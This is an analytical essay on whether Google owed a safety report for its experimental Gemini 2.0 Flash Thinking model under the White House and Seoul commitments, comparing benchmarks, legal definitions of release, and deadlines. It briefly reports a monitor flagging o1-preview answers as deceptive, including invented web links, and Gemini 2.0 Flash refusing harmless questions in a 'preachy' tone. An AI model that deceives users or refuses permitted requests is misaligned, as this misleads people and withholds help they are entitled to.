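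One of OpenAI's tests would have been especially useful for Flash Thinking. OpenAI used another model to check o1-preview's reasoning and answers for deception on about 100,000 prompts. This second model flagged 0.8% of the responses. In about half of those, the reasoning itself indicated that the answer was wrong, as when o1-preview invented web links it could not look up. Google published no comparable rate of contradictions between Flash Thinking's thoughts and its answers.

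OpenAI also addressed the objection that an early model changes too fast to document. It ran many of its tests on a near-final version and warned that the released model might score differently. OpenAI reported that the near-final version solved 26.7% of a set of high-school-level hacking challenges and the final version solved 43.0%.

The two cases differ in that OpenAI presented o1-preview as "a new level of AI capability", which made a report harder to avoid, whereas Google was following a competitor. OpenAI did not keep to this standard either. It published a system card for its Deep Research tool 22 days after releasing the tool in February 2025, the same delay as for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That April it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model".

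## Did the promises cover this model, and when was a report due?

Both sets of promises apply only to the most capable models, so Google could have argued that Flash Thinking was not one of them, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.1. According to a news summary by AllSides (2025), OpenAI did this even though it had advertised GPT-4.1 as better than some of its existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming. Google relied on the experimental label instead, but the argument about capability may be stronger.

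### Was the model capable enough?

The White House commitments cover models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text's examples of that frontier include GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an early analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien found it notable that the government had aimed so explicitly at frontier models.

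"Current" in this clause could mean July 2023, when the companies made the promises, or the day a company releases a model. Under the first reading, the promise covers any model that beats GPT-4 and its contemporaries, which was not difficult by the end of 2024. Under the second, it covers only a model that beats everything already available, so a company in second place never has to report. The second reading fits the word "current" better, but it makes for an odd safety promise, since the second-best model may be nearly as dangerous as the best.

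The Seoul commitments have a lower threshold than the White House commitments. According to the copy in AGORA, they cover general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so they include a model that only equals the most advanced ones. The White House commitments do not cover such a model on the release-day reading.

Google's advertising is the critics' best evidence that Flash Thinking met both standards. In February 2025, Google told app users that the model was "currently ranked as the world's best". It did not name the ranking, but it probably meant Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. The December version ranked first there in every category, though The Decoder noted that the ranking left out the full version of OpenAI's o1 and expected o1 to do better. The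 January version gained 17 points and stayed ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking*. By February, the model was in first place, and *Gemini Thinks Faster* took this to mean that users also preferred it to o1 and DeepSeek-R1, at least for everyday prompts.

Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, though, and people prefer well-presented ones. The Decoder's *Google's new experimental Gemini model leads AI rankings* describes an earlier experimental Gemini that topped the same ranking until the site controlled for formatting. So first place is weak evidence that a model is "overall more powerful" than its rivals.

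Other evidence suggests that Flash Thinking was slightly behind o1. In *Google's new "thinking" model isn't quite as good as o1*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2025) tried the December version on the problems he had used to test o1. It solved the brain teasers that often confuse GPT-4-class models, such as whether 9.9 is more than 9.11. Lee judged it "pretty close" to o1 and far better than any model he had tried that lacked a thinking stage.

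The published scores for the January version show a similar gap. The last row of the table is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.

| Test | Flash Thinking (January) | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 74.2% | 77.3% | 71.5% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 73.3% | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| MMMU (text and images) | 75.4% | 78.2% | – |
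| Epoch Capabilities Index | 134 | 141 | 139 |

o1 was ahead of Flash Thinking on every row. The index is the best available match for the word "overall", and Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Jan 2025)* places the model fourth of the 89 that the group tracked at its release. Epoch AI's *o1* places o1 first of 86 a month earlier. Seven points is a real gap, because the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, by Epoch AI's estimate. On that measure Flash Thinking was about six months behind. Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models goes straight from o1 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is one reason why critics had a stronger case over 2.5 Pro.

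The timing does not support the critics' argument either, because o1 came out first. Epoch AI dates o1's release to 17 December 2024, two days before Flash Thinking's, and OpenAI's system card for the full o1 is dated 5 December.

So neither version of Flash Thinking was in scope on the release-day reading of the White House text, but both almost certainly were on the July 2023 reading. The Seoul text probably covers the January version, which was within about three points of o1 on all three tests and beat DeepSeek-R1 on one of them. The December version is more doubtful. Lee found it close to o1, but it scored 35.5% on the AIME test, less than half of o1's 74.4%.

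Google would still find it awkward to tell governments that this model doesn't match the most advanced ones after telling the public that it is the world's best. The public claim doesn't prove anything about the model's abilities, but it weakens that defence, at least from February 2025.

### Was it a public release?

The White House promise applies to "new significant model public releases", and the Seoul text refers to "deploying" a model. Neither defines its term or makes an exception for experiments.

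In early January, Lee told his readers that "Experimental" in the model's name meant a preview for developers and not a commercial product. That was a fair description at the time, although any developer could get access. It stopped being fair about a month later, when Google offered the model free to everyone with the Gemini app, which was a public release in the ordinary sense of the words.

Lawmakers have since had to define the same idea more carefully. Their definitions did not bind Google in 2024, but they help us check whether the ordinary meaning is too simple.

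California passed its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer deploys a model when it lets outsiders use, change or copy the model, or build it into other software. This definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

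Google could argue that this exclusion covers its experimental releases, since it said it used them to gather feedback. But the exclusion more naturally describes outside testers who get a model early, and Google's other stated reasons for such releases had nothing to do with evaluation. The argument is plausible for the first weeks in AI Studio but very hard to make for the app, where Google offered people help with their own questions.

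SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Google has not published Flash Thinking's total, but it usually gives the "Flash" name to its smaller and cheaper models, so the total may well have been too low for the law to apply.

*Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines "placing on the market" as first supplying a model in the EU as part of a business, even if users pay nothing. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission's examples include access through an API, a chatbot on a website and a mobile app. Google used all three for Flash Thinking.

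The EU AI Act's *Article 2* exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Separate rules let a company test an AI system on real people without placing it on the market, as long as the test is temporary and meets conditions set out elsewhere in the Act. An open-ended release to every user of an app does not look like such a test.

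Both laws therefore exempt some testing, but neither lets a developer claim the exemption just by calling a model experimental.

The EU rules might not have produced a model card, however. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limits, and publish a summary of the training content. Only the summary is for the public. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. Google had scheduled Flash Thinking's shutdown in the API for December 2025, before that deadline.

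The law is still moving towards earlier and stricter checks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. California went further in November 2026, when the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) set out recommendations for mandatory independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. These are only proposals for now, but if the state adopted them, the exact point at which a trial becomes a release would matter much less.

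### When was the report due?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the safety practices of AI companies, objected to the lawmakers' letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro. He argued that Google had promised to report on its models but not to do so by the day of release, and that the same was true of the White House commitments. On this view, Google's card for 2.5 Pro was late only by a standard the critics had set.

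He is right about the wording. Under the Seoul text, companies had to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in France, but the text set no deadline for reports on individual models.

Stein-Perlman had other reasons for disliking the letter. He thought Google was at worst the third-best company at publishing evaluation results, well ahead of Meta and xAI. He also thought public release was the wrong moment to focus on, because most of the risk comes from what companies do with their models internally.

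The people who answered him argued that a promise to inform the public implies informing it in time to be useful, which naturally means at release. If Google had wanted a grace period of, say, two months, it could have asked for one in the text. Another reply was that the delay mattered mainly as a sign of something worse. Under the Seoul text, companies are to assess risks before they deploy a model, and a report that appears weeks late suggests that the tests may have been late too. Google's admission that the UK institute got 2.5 Pro only after the model's release added to this suspicion.

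Stein-Perlman conceded that, on balance, Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5, though he added that he might just not care much about those particular commitments. The discussion also included a good argument that a launch-day deadline could lead companies to rush their evaluations and force safety staff to work on the wrong things, so a deadline of one month after release might be better.

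The White House text supports the critics more than this exchange suggests. Its opening principles include a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public", which they explain as testing the products and "making the results of those assessments public". That comes close to setting a deadline, although it appears in the preamble and not in the numbered promise. The stated purpose of the sixth commitment is to help users understand the capabilities and limits of the systems they use, which a report can do only while people are still using the model.

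SB 53 requires the developer of a new frontier model, or a substantially changed version of one, to publish a report by the time it deploys the model. A model card can serve as the report. A California Senate press release describes the bill as codifying the voluntary commitments that Google and others had made. Even so, the deadline in SB 53 is poor evidence that Google had agreed in 2023 or 2024 to publish by release, because legislators also add requirements to a law when earlier promises left them out.

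Most of this argument doesn't matter for Flash Thinking. A missing deadline can excuse a late report, such as the first card for 2.5 Pro, which took 22 days, or the card for 2.0 Flash, which took 69, but a promise to publish with no date attached is still a promise to publish. Two months from Flash Thinking's first release ended on 19 February 2025. On 23 November 2026, 704 days after that release, Google DeepMind's index still had no card for the model, and its scheduled shutdown date in the API had passed almost a year earlier. If the promises covered Flash Thinking, Google kept them only if some other document counts as the report.

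### Could the Gemini 2.0 Flash card stand in?

Google built Flash Thinking on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the Gemini 2.0 Flash model card does not mention Flash Thinking, and Google has not presented the card as covering it. Google published the card on 15 April 2025, 117 days after Flash Thinking's debut and 84 days after the January update.

It describes some versions of Flash Thinking better than others. The output limit for the January version comes from PromptHub's catalogue entry, *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Mode overview*.

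| | Gemini 2.0 Flash, from its card | Flash Thinking, December | Flash Thinking, January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest reply | 8,192 tokens | About 8,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 60.1% | 58.6% | 74.2% |
| MMMU (text and images) | 71.7% | 70.7% | 75.4% |

The figures on the card are close to those for the December version, though 2.0 Flash did slightly better on both tests. That is partly because the card covers the finished model of February 2025, while Flash Thinking was based on an earlier experimental version. But the January version scored 14 points higher in science and could write replies almost eight times as long.

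Mathematics scores are harder to compare because Google used different tests. The card lists 2.0 Flash at 90.9% on MATH, a set of problems in subjects such as algebra and geometry, and 63.5% on HiddenMath, a set of unpublished competition-style problems. It has no result for AIME 2024, the test on which Flash Thinking's score doubled between versions. A reader could not have told from the card how good Flash Thinking was at mathematics, the subject in which it improved most.

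The card's list of weaknesses fits Flash Thinking even less well. Google warns that 2.0 Flash may have trouble with "complex logical deduction", which it describes as a general limitation of models of this kind. Flash Thinking was meant to do better at such problems, and Google promised on its developer page that it would reason better than the experimental 2.0 Flash. The warning may still have applied to Flash Thinking to some degree, but readers can't determine how much from the card.

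The safety results are thin even for 2.0 Flash. They come from automated tests and show only the change from Gemini 1.5 Pro, not how often either model broke the rules. Violations of Google's content policies fell by one percentage point for text, both in general and across languages, but rose by 1.5 points for responses to images. The tone of refusals improved by 1.5 points, and the model's ability to follow instructions while staying safe did not change. Google says the main remaining problems are excessive refusals and a tone that could be "preachy". The model sometimes refused to answer harmless questions such as "Do I sound Italian?"

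Some of this probably carries over to Flash Thinking. Google filtered 2.0 Flash's training data for safety, and a model that starts from 2.0 Flash keeps that benefit. Safety filters that Google applies at the product level could work the same way regardless of the model.

The scores are much less likely to carry over, because they depend heavily on the later stages of training, where Google changed Flash Thinking. The differences from Gemini 1.5 Pro were only 1 to 1.5 points, so even a small effect from the additional training could have cancelled or reversed them. The card also has no results for written reasoning, which users of Flash Thinking could read and which might contain harmful material even when the final answer did not.

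The card lists tests under the Frontier Safety Framework among its evaluation types but gives no results from them, so there are no dangerous-capability results to carry over. Better reasoning would be more likely to change those results than any others.

Google's practice also counts against using one card for both models. It published a separate card for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a smaller relative of 2.0 Flash, five days before the card for 2.0 Flash. Google DeepMind's index has a joint entry for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, but it names both models.
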